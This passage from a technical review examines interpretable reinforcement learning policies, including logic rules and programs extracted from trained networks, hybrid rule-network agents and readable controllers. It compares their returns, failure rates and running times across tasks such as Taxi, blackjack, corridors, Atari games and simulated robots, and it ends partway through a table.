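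The agent observes only a state number from 0 to 499:

$$\text{state} = \big((\text{row}\times 5 + \text{column})\times 5 + \text{passenger}\big)\times 4 + \text{hotel},$$

where "passenger" is one of the four squares or "in the taxi". Baugh and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to jumps in this number, which changes by 100 when the taxi moves one row. But each state has its own input, so any two states differ in exactly two inputs, however far apart their numbers are. The bigger problem is probably that the inputs don't show what states have in common. "The passenger is in the taxi" is true in 100 states, and no atom expresses it. Only one state atom can be true at a time, so a single AND can express this condition only by excluding the other 400 states. With separate inputs for row, column, passenger and hotel, as in blackjack, 19 inputs would cover everything and the condition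 would be one atom.

With the PPO settings that worked for the MLP, training also ends before δ reaches 1. Each round collects 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 steps, so 3 million steps allow only 22 full rounds, fewer than the 25 increases δ needs.

Baugh and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, already trained model. A neural DNF-MT with 64 AND nodes received the same observations as a trained MLP and learned to output the same action probabilities. Distillation needs no exploration, because the MLP supplies a target probability for every action in each state.

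The table gives average returns with standard errors over ten runs, each tested on a million episodes. An agent can always take its most probable action or sample an action according to its probabilities.

| Actor | Most probable action | Drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.865 ± 0.066 | 7.550 ± 0.011 |
| Distilled neural DNF-MT | 7.926 ± 0.009 | 7.424 ± 0.009 |
| The same after pruning and thresholding | not reported | 7.604 ± 0.139 |

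The copy does about as well as the MLP, so a neural DNF-MT can represent a good Taxi policy, and the difficulty was in learning one from reward.

With sampled actions, the score was 7.604 after extraction, higher than the distilled actors' 7.424 before it. Baugh and colleagues write that performance dropped after extraction, but this is true only in comparison with the score for choosing the most probable action instead of sampling. The standard error is a clearer sign of damage, as it grew about fifteenfold. In two of the ten evaluations with sampled actions, some episodes hit the time limit.

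When the processed actors always took the most probable action, they failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. An unfinished episode returns at most −200, compared with about 8 for a normal one. If all starts are equally likely, these failures alone lower the average return by at least 208 × 3.3/300 ≈ 2.3, to about 5.6. The published returns don't show this drop.

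Sampling actions from the policy hides the problem because an occasional random move gets the agent out of a loop, as in the corridor with wall sensors. Thresholding moves the AND outputs to exactly 1 or −1, which may also have made the policy more likely to choose the correct action in states where it already favored that action. That could explain why the average return rose.

The MLP is not used once the copy is trained, so the extracted program describes the entire acting policy. The program is hard to read because its rules list hundreds of excluded states. It is also impractical to run. One Taxi episode in ProbLog had not finished after 30 minutes, so the returns in the last row come from the processed network.

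### Extracting a Prolog program from a frozen network

The copy can also be a program from the start. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, takes a network trained with PPO, freezes it and writes its behaviour as a program in Prolog, a logic language that tries rules in order. The first test task, KeyDoor, has two rooms joined by a locked door. The agent has to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal, which earns 1, and every step costs 0.01. The method has three stages:

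1. Record the network's most probable action in each of the 16,944 reachable states.
2. Build a list of rules one at a time, preferring rules that cover many of these states and give the network's action in most of them. States that the network visits often count for more. A default rule at the end catches whatever is left.
3. Add, delete or reorder rules, and keep a change only if the program's return rises by a set margin.

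The last stage uses reward, so the program can outperform the network. Because KeyDoor is small and fully known, solving a system of linear equations gives the exact return, so a lucky test run cannot cause a change to be accepted. The process must stop because each accepted change raises the return by at least the margin, and the return has a maximum.

One resulting program begins as follows:

```
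act(S, move(D)) :- dir_to(S, goal, D), !.
act(S, pickup) :- on_key(S), \+ door_open(S),
                  \+ same_room_goal(S), !.
act(S, move(D)) :- dir_to(S, key, D), !.
act(S, toggle) :- adj_door(S), carrying(S), !.
```

`S` is the state and `D` is a direction. The `!` makes Prolog stop at the first rule that applies. While the door is locked, there is no path to the goal, so `dir_to(S, goal, D)` fails and Prolog moves on to the rules about the key. The order of the rules therefore affects what the program means, unlike in the ASP programs.

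The predicate `dir_to` is a shortest-path search written by a programmer, not learned by the network. The extracted rules determine where to go next, and the search finds a route there around walls.

Garrido-Merchán ran the method on 15 fully trained networks and on 15 whose training stopped early, at 299,008 steps. The method produced six-rule programs from the fully trained networks, and all of these programs reached the best possible return, 0.812, before any editing. Their return was 0.038 higher than the networks' when the networks sampled their actions.

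From the undertrained networks, the unedited programs had an interquartile mean return of 0.603 (the average of the middle half of the runs), and ten of the 15 did worse than the network with drawn actions. At most two edits then brought 14 programs to 0.812 and the last to 0.811. (The paper's introduction counts all 15 as optimal.)

The unedited programs did badly because they imitate the network's most probable action, and always taking that action was a poor policy at that stage. The edited programs beat that policy by 0.57 on average, but they beat the same networks by only 0.10 when the networks sampled their actions. Loops are again a likely reason that always taking the most probable action did worse than sampling.

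### How much a disagreement costs

Fidelity is the share of states in which the program chooses the same action as the network, weighted by how often the agent visits them. For the undertrained networks, the edited programs had a fidelity of only about 0.71 but almost perfect returns. This can happen because some disagreements affect the return much less than others.

An identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 gives the exact cost. Let J_N be the expected discounted return of the network when it takes its most probable action, and J_P that of the program. Then

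$$J_N - J_P = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t A_P(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where s_t and a_t are the states and actions on the network's path. A_P(s, a) is the advantage from the earlier section on training, calculated with the program's values. It measures what the program would gain by taking action a once and then continuing as usual. Where the two agree, the advantage is zero, so only disagreements contribute to the sum.

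In the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.99, suppose the network follows the shortest route and the program copies it everywhere except in cell 2, where the program goes left. The program then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, for a discounted return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 from any cell. The network's return is −1 − 0.99 − 0.98 = −2.97, so the gap is 97.03.

The identity gives the same number from the single disagreement. Going right in cell 2 ends the episode with a reward of −1, so its advantage is −1 + 100 = 99. The network reaches cell 2 after two steps, so the weight is 0.99² = 0.9801 and the result is 0.9801 × 99 = 97.03.

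On an open floor, by contrast, if the program always goes up first where the network goes right first, the two may disagree in many states. The program still performs just as well, because both routes are equally short.

A bound that uses only the disagreement rate has to allow for the worst case. If ε is the rate and R the size of the largest reward, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2R\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

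For the fully trained networks, ε was 0.05, which gives a bound of about 990 on a task where no return exceeds 1. Garrido-Merchán instead added up the sizes of the actual advantages and got 0.073, exactly the true difference, which was in the program's favour. This requires knowing the program's value in every relevant state, which is possible only in a small environment with known rules.

### Larger grids and continuous control

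A second task, DoorKey, is a similar puzzle on grids of different sizes. Garrido-Merchán extracted programs from networks trained on the 8×8 grid and ran them unchanged on the other sizes. For comparison, Garrido-Merchán fitted decision trees to the same networks with two standard methods, CART and VIPER. Some trees used the same relational predicates as the rules, and others used the coordinates of the agent and the objects. The returns are interquartile means over 15 runs.

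| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| CART, relational | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER, relational | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

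The relational trees transfer as well as the rules do, so the benefit comes from the predicates rather than from the use of logic, as Garrido-Merchán also concludes. One of those predicates is again a hand-written shortest-path search that works on a grid of any size, so much of the successful transfer is due to the search.

The printed DoorKey program also seems to contain a fault that readers can find in the rules but not in the scores. One rule toggles the door whenever the agent faces it, with or without the key. This rule comes before the one for walking to the key, so an agent that starts out facing the locked door would apparently keep toggling it until time ran out.

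Rules are harder to apply to continuous control. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and observes four numbers, with no objects or relations to reason about. Garrido-Merchán divided each number's range into B intervals and let the rules test only whether a value lies above or below a boundary.

The method can no longer list every possible state, so it uses DAgger, an older imitation technique. The program plays, the network labels the states the program reaches, and the method rebuilds the program with these added examples. LunarLander, a landing task with eight observed numbers, shows why this is necessary. Programs built only from the network's own flights agreed with it increasingly as B increased, but they still crashed, with returns between −467 and −240. Small errors took the lander into states the network had never visited.

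| Task | Numbers observed | Network's return | Program's return at B = 12 | Program minus CART | Program minus VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 489.8 | 479.6 | −78.5 | −76.2 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84.3 | −84.7 | −15.0 | −14.0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 221 | 155 | not reported | not reported |

The last two columns average over six values of B from 2 to 12. CartPole's maximum return is 500, so the trees can be ahead by only about 20 at B = 12, and most of the rules' deficit must come from coarser settings. Still, the rules did worse than both trees in all 15 runs.

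They also lost in all 15 runs on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed arm. Garrido-Merchán labels that result "matches", which overstates it. The ordered list beat an earlier method that extracts unordered rules by about 60 points on each task.

Geometry partly limits what threshold rules can do, as in the earlier staircase example. Garrido-Merchán proves in general that the smallest possible error for a slanted boundary shrinks only in proportion to 1/B, while the number of grid cells along the boundary grows like B^(d−1) for d inputs. At B = 12, that is on the order of 12³ = 1,728 cells for four inputs and 12⁷ ≈ 36 million for eight. The programs are much smaller than this because one rule can cover many cells. The LunarLander program grew to about 300 rules and still agreed with the network in only about 78% of states.

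### Describing a network that keeps running

Someone who runs the Prolog program can inspect everything that chooses actions, including the hand-written search. If the network still chooses the actions, the program's fidelity matters more than its own return. An edited program with a fidelity of 0.71 would be a bad guide to the network's behavior, even though it plays better.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, deal with this second situation. They record an agent's behaviour and learn ASP rules from it with inductive logic programming, using predicates that people have defined. The rules never control the agent. They serve to measure it in four ways:

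- The activation rate measures how well the rules for an action match what the agent really does.
- Feature coverage measures how much each predicate matters to the decisions.
- Syntactic distance compares how two sets of rules are written.
- Semantic distance compares what they mean.

The distances can track one agent during training or compare several agents that learn together. They can distinguish agents that earn the same return with quite different strategies. Wording and meaning need separate measures because two rules can be written differently but always give the same answer, as `action(left) :- in_s_1.` and `action(left) :- in_s_1, not in_s_0.` do in the corridor.

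Veronese and colleagues use the activation rate to see which actions an agent is most confident about. However, a low rate may mean either that the agent is unsure or that it is following a consistent strategy that depends on something for which nobody defined a predicate. The rules fit badly in either case, so the reader can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right.

### Sharing control between rules and a network

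BlendRL, by Shindo and colleagues, uses both rules and a neural network to choose actions, whereas NUDGE uses only its rules after training. Garrido-Merchán describes BlendRL as a single trainable model that blends a symbolic policy with a neural one.

In a simple blend, a gate assigns a share β to the rules and the rest to the network:

$$\pi(a) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{rules}}(a) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{net}}(a).$$

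The value of β determines how far the rules can be trusted as an explanation. Since the network's probability for any action lies between 0 and 1, the blended probability can differ from the rules' own by at most 1 − β. Suppose the rules give "up" a probability of 0.8. If β is 0.9, the agent goes up with a probability between 0.72 and 0.82, whatever the network computes. If β is 0.3, the range is 0.24 to 0.94, and the rules are a poor guide to what the agent will do. A reader therefore needs to see the gate's output, β, as well as the rules, and the gate can itself be a neural network.

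Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, use a blend of this form in a system called H²RL, which they tested on Atari games. Their rules don't choose joystick actions. They choose among options, which are small policies trained beforehand for subtasks such as climbing up or using a hammer. If the rules select option o with probability π_logic(o), their side of the blend is

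$$\pi_{\text{rules}}(a) = \sum_o \pi_{\text{logic}}(o)\,\pi_o(a).$$

The options can be neural networks too. A reader can then see why the agent chose to climb but not how it chooses each movement while climbing.

### Rules that disappear after training

H²RL uses the blended policy only in the first stage of training, when PPO trains the network and the gate while the rules and options contribute actions. Ye and colleagues then remove the rules, options and gate, and continue training the network alone in the ordinary way.

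The method is designed for games in which easy points distract the agent from the real goal. In Kangaroo, the agent should climb to the top floor, but it can also earn points by punching enemies on the ground. Standard PPO scored 14,592 this way and did not reach the second floor in any test.

The first stage can teach the network slowly. When the blended agent takes an action, the gradient for the network is multiplied by the network's share of that action's probability,

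$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{net}}(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

If β is 0.5, the rules and the network have equal weight. When the rules climb with probability 0.9 and the network with probability 0.1, the combined policy climbs with probability 0.5. The network contributes 0.05 of that, a share of 0.1. The smaller its share, the less the network learns from an action, so it learns least from actions it would rarely have chosen itself, which are the ones the rules are meant to teach.

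Two other algorithms, DQN and C51, learn the value of each action. For these, Ye and colleagues used a more direct method. They used the rules and options to play, stored the experience and trained the network on it. The table shows average scores without this preparation and after the first stage.

| Game | PPO alone | PPO prepared | DQN alone | DQN prepared | C51 alone | C51 prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
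| Seaquest | 3,247 | 1,802 | 3,259 | 1,966 | 4,381 | 2,774 |
| Kangaroo | 14,592 | 2,754 | 14,822 | 114,665 | 13,854 | 8,193 |
| DonkeyKong | 4,536 | 87,780 | 3,205 | 6,887 | 3,393 | 183,645 |

Ye and colleagues call the method a "universal pretraining substrate", but the pretrained networks scored lower in five of the nine cases, including all three on Seaquest. They suggest that their rules or options for Seaquest were not good enough. PPO improved in the second stage, ending with 131,842 on Kangaroo and 216,793 on DonkeyKong, though the DonkeyKong result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 125,655.

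Score is also a doubtful measure here, because the games were chosen for their misleading scores. On Kangaroo, the prepared C51 agent scored lower than plain C51, but it reached the fourth floor in every test, while plain C51 never left the ground floor. The rules and options on their own reached the fourth floor in only 30% of tests. So, at least with DQN and C51, the networks became better at the intended task than the rules they had learned from.

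Ye and colleagues report that H²RL and its variants outperformed every other system they tested, including BlendRL and NUDGE. Part of their advantage over plain PPO and DQN comes from extra human help, since people wrote the rules for each game and defined the subtasks. The options were also trained separately on modified versions of the games.

The final policy needs neither rules nor a list of objects, so it runs as fast as any other network of its size, but it is a black box again. Its weights came partly from a readable plan, but it may stop following that plan after further training on the same misleading score. To check whether it has, one has to test where the agent goes, as Ye and colleagues did by counting floors.

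## Performance compared with black-box policies

A readable policy can be worse than a black-box policy in four ways. A network of ANDs and ORs may earn a lower return than an MLP, and translating the network into a program may lower the return further. Some training runs may fail altogether, and the finished program may be slow to run. A single score for the extracted program combines the two drops in return and does not show failed runs or slow execution.

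### How Baugh and colleagues measured returns

Baugh and colleagues trained 16 actors of each kind on every corridor and 10 on blackjack and Taxi, each from a different random seed. They ran each actor for a million episodes and averaged its returns. The tables below give the mean of these averages ± its standard error, which estimates how much the mean would typically vary across repeats of the experiment with new seeds.

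Comparing blackjack policies takes a million hands because single results vary widely. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so the standard deviation is about 0.95 per hand. Averaging over that many hands still leaves a random error of about 0.001, and some policies differ by only about 0.005.

The two baselines are an MLP actor and a Q-table. In the corridors and blackjack, the MLP actor has as many hidden units as the neural DNF-MT has AND nodes. The Q-table stores an estimated return for every pair of observation and action. Its agent picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a random one instead.

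Baugh and colleagues ran the extracted ASP programs directly, but ProbLog was too slow for a million episodes, so the returns they list for ProbLog programs come from the pruned and thresholded network, just before the rules are written out. They consider this acceptable because the network and the program give the same action probabilities to three decimal places. This is convincing at least for blackjack, where changing one action's probability by 0.001 changes the expected result of a hand by at most 0.002, which is small compared with the losses reported below.

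### Returns in the corridors

The table covers each of the three corridors with both kinds of observation. The best possible returns are for agents without memory and account for the 50-step limit, so the five-cell value is −13.4 rather than the −13.5 calculated earlier.

| Corridor | Agent observes | Best possible | Q-table | MLP | Neural DNF-MT | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
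| 4 cells | cell number | −3 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 5 cells | cell number | −4 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 11 cells | cell number | −4 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 4 cells | walls | −9.0 | −30.68 | −9.34 ± 0.02 | −9.34 ± 0.02 | −9.61 ± 0.13 |
| 5 cells | walls | −13.4 | −31.46 | −14.30 ± 0.05 | −14.21 ± 0.03 | −15.36 ± 0.19 |
| 11 cells | walls | −16.5 | −31.24 | −17.63 ± 0.05 | −17.43 ± 0.06 | −17.36 ± 0.18 |

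When the agent sees its cell number, every method finds the shortest route and translation costs nothing.

With wall sensors, the Q-table does badly because its preferred actions form a deterministic policy, and only its occasional random moves get the agent to the goal. The MLP is a more useful comparison. The neural DNF-MT performs as well as the MLP or slightly better in all three corridors, so the AND-and-OR structure doesn't reduce performance here. Both models fall short of the best possible return by similar amounts, perhaps because they were trained with the same entropy bonus.

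Translation has a less consistent effect. It adds 0.27 steps in the four-cell corridor, only about twice the standard error, and 1.15 steps in the five-cell corridor, too much to be chance. In the 11-cell corridor it makes no clear difference. Pruning's 0.001 limit is too small to explain the loss in the five-cell corridor, so thresholding must have changed some action probabilities by much more.

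The programs also vary more in performance than the networks they come from. In the five-cell corridor, the standard deviation between runs (the standard error multiplied by √16) rises from about 0.12 before translation to 0.77 after it. The five-cell program examined earlier has an expected return of about −14.2, which is over a step better than the average extracted program. Someone who trains and translates a single actor may well get a worse program.

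### Returns in blackjack

For blackjack, Baugh and colleagues also report how often each policy wins and how far it diverges from a reference policy in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Divergence is the share of states in which the policy's most probable action differs from the reference action.

| Policy | Action taken | Return | Win rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | the one in the table | −0.050 ± 0.001 | 42.94% | – |
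| MLP | most probable | −0.045 ± 0.000 | 43.24% | 15.87% |
| Neural DNF-MT | most probable | −0.050 ± 0.001 | 42.82% | 20.66% |
| MLP | drawn | −0.057 ± 0.001 | 42.84% | 15.87% |
| Neural DNF-MT | drawn | −0.068 ± 0.001 | 42.17% | 20.00% |
| Extracted program | drawn | −0.099 ± 0.007 | 40.79% | 27.92% |

Of the three policies that sample their actions, the MLP loses an average of 57 over a thousand hands at a stake of 1 each, the neural DNF-MT loses 68 and the extracted program loses 99. Changing the architecture from the MLP to the neural DNF-MT accounts for 11 of the 42-point gap between the MLP and the program. Translating the neural DNF-MT into the program accounts for the other 31, or about three quarters. The program's average is the least certain of the three, but moving it by one standard error either way keeps translation's share between 69% and 78%. Measured by win rate, the share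 is about two thirds.

A better network would therefore help less than a better translation. Splitting AND nodes instead of thresholding them might recover part of the loss.

Sampling actions itself lowers the score, because a deterministic policy can be optimal in this version of the game. When the neural DNF-MT always takes its most probable action, its score improves from −0.068 to −0.050, and its gap to the MLP shrinks from 0.011 to 0.005. Baugh and colleagues don't report a score for the extracted program under this rule, so it isn't known how much of the translation loss would remain.

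Divergence is a poor measure of mistakes. The MLP disagrees with the reference in almost a sixth of the states and still earns a higher return. The measure counts every state equally, including hands that rarely occur and hands where hitting and sticking are about equally good. The paper also gives two slightly different figures for the neural DNF-MT, although sampling actions shouldn't affect the measure. Still, the increase in divergence from about 20% to 27.92% shows that translation changed the preferred action in at least 7% of states, and the lower return shows that these changes were harmful overall.

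The architecture also loses little performance in classification. On the ten datasets described earlier, the networks that Baugh and colleagues trained were never more than 0.014 below an MLP in F1. The neural DNF-MT beat the MLP by 0.094 on car ratings and by 0.031 on forest cover, where a random forest beat it by 0.083.

### Failed runs in Door Corridor

For Door Corridor, the results table lists the best possible return, −8.000 ± 0.000, for the MLP, the neural DNF-MT and the extracted ASP programs. On this evidence, making the policy readable does not reduce the return.

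But only 26 of the 32 actors learned to finish the task, and 25 of those produced working programs. Baugh and colleagues counted a program as working only if it output exactly one action at every step and reached the goal.

An actor that never finishes has a return of −270. With the six failures included, the mean would be

$$\frac{26\times(-8) + 6\times(-270)}{32} \approx -57,$$

and the standard error could not be zero. The published −8 must therefore leave the failed runs out. The table's caption also states 16 runs for this task, not 32, and the paper doesn't explain how the two numbers are related.

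An actor that learns the task usually gives a perfect program, but about one run in five fails to learn it. With only 32 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 9% and 35%. Baugh and colleagues blame the auxiliary losses, but they don't report how many MLP runs failed. Some of the failures may come from the task or the PPO settings rather than the rules.

Failed runs are a fairly minor problem in a simulator. They are easy to recognise because the agent doesn't reach the goal, and at 25 successes in 32 attempts, it takes 1.3 runs on average to get a working program. Results were much worse on Taxi, where PPO never produced a working actor.

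### Running time

Baugh and colleagues timed the policies on a laptop processor, an Apple M1 Pro. The table gives seconds per episode, with episodes run one at a time.

| Task | MLP | Neural DNF-MT | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 0.00023 | 0.00056 | 2.16 (ProbLog) |
| Taxi | 0.0017 | 0.0050 | unfinished after 30 minutes (ProbLog) |
| Door Corridor | 0.0010 | 0.0037 | 0.025 (ASP) |

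The neural DNF-MT takes two to four times as long as the MLP. With eight copies of the environment running in parallel, the difference falls to about a third in blackjack and Taxi. (The parallel times for Door Corridor are hard to believe. They imply that eight copies made the neural DNF-MT 330 times faster.)

The ASP program is about seven times slower than the network. It takes about three milliseconds per decision in an eight-step episode, which is fast enough for many uses.

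ProbLog is about 3,900 times slower than the network in blackjack. It takes 2.16 seconds per hand, so each of Baugh and colleagues' ten runs of a million hands would have taken 25 days. In a separate test, a blackjack program with 58 annotated disjunctions averaged 7 seconds for a single decision. The two times are inconsistent unless the tests used different programs or different mixtures of observations. In artificial programs with up to 18 disjunctions, the time grew roughly exponentially with the number of disjunctions, though Baugh and colleagues warn that real policies have a different form.

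Much of this delay comes from using a general-purpose solver. A few lines of ordinary code could evaluate the AND rules, find the one annotated disjunction that applies and read off its probabilities. Blackjack also has only a few hundred observations, so Baugh and colleagues could have queried ProbLog once for each, stored the answers and used them to test the ProbLog policies directly. The separate test made 380 queries in 44 minutes.

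### What small tasks can show

These tasks are small enough that the best return can be calculated exactly and used to measure how much return a policy loses and at which stage. PPO can also train an AND-and-OR network to the optimum, at least on easy problems like these.

Every method reaches the best return in the corridors with cell numbers, so those tasks can't show which method is better. The precision of the results can also be misleading. These corridors and Door Corridor have a fixed start and no randomness, so an actor that always takes its most probable action repeats the same episode a million times. An error of ±0.000 then means that all the actors in the average follow an equally short route. It doesn't reflect how they act in states off that route, such as cell 8 in the 11-cell corridor.

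Among the tasks on which PPO trained the actor, only blackjack regularly presents the agent with hundreds of different observations, and the extracted program did clearly worse than the MLP on it. One task isn't enough to establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that the perfect scores elsewhere would carry over to larger problems.

Baugh and colleagues also didn't compare their programs with other readable policies. A decision tree might have done as well on blackjack, and the first-order systems described earlier were tested on different tasks. Finally, in all of these tasks the agent chooses from a short list of actions. A robot has to set a continuous force at each joint, and the current neural DNF-MT can't output continuous values.

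### Readable policies for simulated robots

Researchers have compared other readable policies with stronger baselines on larger tasks. In *SMOSE* (2025), Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues trained readable controllers for six simulated machines, including a four-legged robot (Ant) and a two-legged one (Walker). Each controller has eight "experts", formulas that compute a force for every joint as a weighted sum of the observed numbers, with fixed weights. A router scores each expert, also with a weighted sum, and the expert with the highest score controls the machine.

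These policies contain no logic rules, but they are useful for comparison because the trained controller is already in its readable form. No conversion step can lower its performance, so any deficit must come from the form itself or from training.

Vincze and colleagues trained the readable controllers and ordinary networks of several sizes with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as high returns. They trained ten policies of each kind and tested each policy on 100 episodes. The large network has at least about 70,000 parameters, and the small one has roughly as many as the readable controller, which has between 360 and about 3,800.

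| Task | Large network | Small network | Readable controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,358 | 4,021 | 4,224 |
| Hopper | 2,636 | 3,224 | 2,816 |
| Ant | 5,255 | 4,894 | 3,245 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,810 | 8,992 | 7,310 |
| Reacher | −3.75 | −4.02 | −5.49 |
| Swimmer | 68.6 | 71.9 | 45.4 |

On Walker and Hopper, the readable controller performs about as well as the large network, given how much the results vary. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, it gets a little under two thirds of the network's reward.

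The small network's scores help to explain these deficits. On HalfCheetah, the readable controller scores 4,500 points below the large network. The small network, which is just as opaque as the large one, scores 2,818 points below it, so more than half of the gap may be due to size alone. On Ant, size accounts for only 361 of the 2,010 points lost, and most of the loss comes from the readable form or its training. Vincze and colleagues report that three of the ten Ant runs ended below average and lowered the result, so unreliable training contributes to the loss.

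They also list PPO scores from a published benchmark, which their controller beats on every task except Swimmer. Comparing the readable controller only with PPO would therefore have made it look better than black-box policies in general. Baugh and colleagues used only one neural baseline, an MLP trained with PPO, but a stronger baseline could not have changed the result on tasks where the MLP reached the optimum.

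The Swimmer results also suggest that readable policies don't always perform worse than black-box ones. Readable programs found by genetic programming, which mutates and recombines candidate programs, scored about 280, roughly three times the score of the best network in the comparison. Vincze and colleagues read that figure off a plot in another paper, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large.

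### Translation loss on larger tasks

For translation, the closest parallel at this scale is *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026). It studies policies written as nested if-else statements, where each condition tests a weighted sum of the observed numbers. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains a mixture of such programs with gradients, keeps only the most probable one, and trains it further.

Suppose the mixture assigns a probability of 0.6 to a short program and 0.4 to a longer one. Keeping only the short program discards 40% of the probability in the policy that earned the reward. The table shows the effect on average returns over three runs.

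| Task | PPO network | π-PRL mixture | Program extracted from it | After further training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pusher2D | −87.1 | −82.4 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

On the hurdle and maze tasks, the mixture works but the program extracted from it fails badly. Further training recovers only part of the loss, because extraction has removed branches and the remaining program may be too simple for the task. The loss from extraction is much larger than any that Baugh and colleagues measured. PPO also does very badly on these two tasks, so beating it there isn't strong evidence for readable policies.

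Hu and colleagues' own method, DiPRL, makes the mixture settle on one program during training. It adds a penalty on the entropy H of the program probabilities, which falls to zero as one program takes all the probability. If m is the total probability of the programs that extraction discards, then

$$m \le 1 - e^{-H}.$$

For the 0.6 and 0.4 mixture, H is 0.67 and the bound is 0.49, slightly above the true value of 0.4. If training lowers H to 0.05, extraction can discard at most 5%.

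This bound covers only the choice of program, but extraction also replaces each soft condition, which can be partly true, with a hard one. The neural DNF-MT has a similar problem when thresholding replaces soft AND outputs with exact truth values.

Strong pressure towards a single program can also hurt training if it comes before the useful branches have developed. Hu and colleagues tried several fixed strengths for the penalty and found none that worked reliably on every task, so DiPRL adjusts the strength during training. Even then, its maze program earned 220, compared with 363 for the unrestricted mixture. Some of the performance previously lost in translation was now lost during training, but the resulting program could still do the task.

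## Reading and editing the extracted programs

An extracted program that earns less reward than its network is worth using only if it is easier to read and edit. How much easier depends mostly on its length. The programs that Baugh and colleagues extracted range from two rules for the four-cell corridor to hundreds for blackjack.

### What a reader can do with three rules

The program for the 11-cell corridor is short enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in cell 7, the goal is cell 3, and the controls are switched in cells 5 to 8.

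```
conj_3 :- not in_s_7, not in_s_6, not in_s_5.
action(right) :- not conj_3.
action(left) :- conj_3.
```

The first rule excludes cell 6, so `conj_3` is false there and the agent goes right. Predicting the same action from the 58 weights and biases of this corridor's MLP requires computing four tanh values and doing dozens of additions.

A reader can also trace a mistake to its source. As described earlier, an agent placed in cell 8 moves back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever. It chooses "left" in cell 8 because `conj_3` is true there, and `conj_3` is true because the first rule doesn't exclude cell 8. Adding `not in_s_8` to that rule fixes the mistake without changing the action in any other cell. With an MLP, one would have to calculate which weights to change and then test whether the change affected other cells.

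Checking every cell shows that the original program reaches the goal only from cells 4 to 7. An agent that starts in cell 9 or 10 ends up in the loop at cell 8, and the added condition fixes this too. In cells 0, 1 and 2, the agent goes left, away from the goal, and gets stuck against the wall. Fixing this takes three more conditions, `not in_s_0`, `not in_s_1` and `not in_s_2`.

A tester could check the MLP just as thoroughly by running it on all 11 cells. Rules are more useful when there are too many inputs to try. Door Corridor allows about five billion observations, but its program uses only four atoms, so there are 16 combinations to check. Turning right requires `a_5` and `a_8`, moving forward requires `a_2`, and toggling requires `a_3`. The program gives exactly one action in seven combinations, no action in three and more than one in six. Whether the nine bad combinations ever occur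 depends on the encoder, but a tester now knows to look for them.

Comparing the rules in pairs is enough to find every possible clash, because two rules can never apply together if one requires an atom that the other forbids. Proving that at least one rule always applies is harder, and no known method is fast for every set of rules. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) gave symbolic verification as a reason to write policies as programs.

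### The blackjack program

The larger blackjack program has 37 rules for intermediate conditions and 201 annotated disjunctions. The intermediate rules are readable one at a time:

```
conj_5 :- hand(20), \+ dealer(1), \+ dealer(9),
          \+ dealer(10), \+ usable_ace.
```

This condition holds when the agent has 20 without a usable ace and the dealer shows anything except an ace, a 9 or a 10. The reader can't tell from the rule whether the agent sticks. To find out, the reader has to evaluate all 37 conditions and then find the one disjunction that matches them. The bodies of the disjunctions contain 201 × 37 = 7,437 conditions in total.

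In their textbook, Sutton and Barto count 200 blackjack states in which the player has a real decision to make, based on ten possible sums (12 to 21), ten possible dealer cards, and whether the player has a usable ace. With a sum of 11 or less, the player should always hit, because another card can't take the hand over 21. Including those hands gives 280 situations. The program has 201 disjunctions, one more than the number of real decisions, and each covers only 1.4 situations on average. A table with one probability per situation would describe the same policy and fit on a page. Baugh and colleagues use such grids to show where their policies differ from the textbook's.

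The encoding accounts for part of the program's length. Another of its rules is

```
conj_4 :- \+ hand(17), \+ hand(18), \+ hand(19), \+ hand(20),
          \+ hand(21), \+ hand(22), \+ hand(28).
```

Hands of 22 and 28 have already lost, so in practice the rule means "the hand is below 17". The network has a separate input for every sum and no information about the order of the sums, so the rule has to list the exceptions. A decision tree that receives the sum as a number can make the same test in one step.

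### The Taxi program

Exactly one of Taxi's 500 state atoms is true at a time, so any rule that covers several states has to consist entirely of negations. One of the printed rules excludes more than 150 states. The shortest is

```
conj_5 :- \+ state(16), \+ state(97), \+ state(123),
          \+ state(136), \+ state(479).
```

To find out what these numbers mean, a reader has to reverse the formula that combines the taxi's position, the passenger and the hotel. Counting rows and columns from 0, the five states are as follows:

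| State | Taxi | Passenger | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
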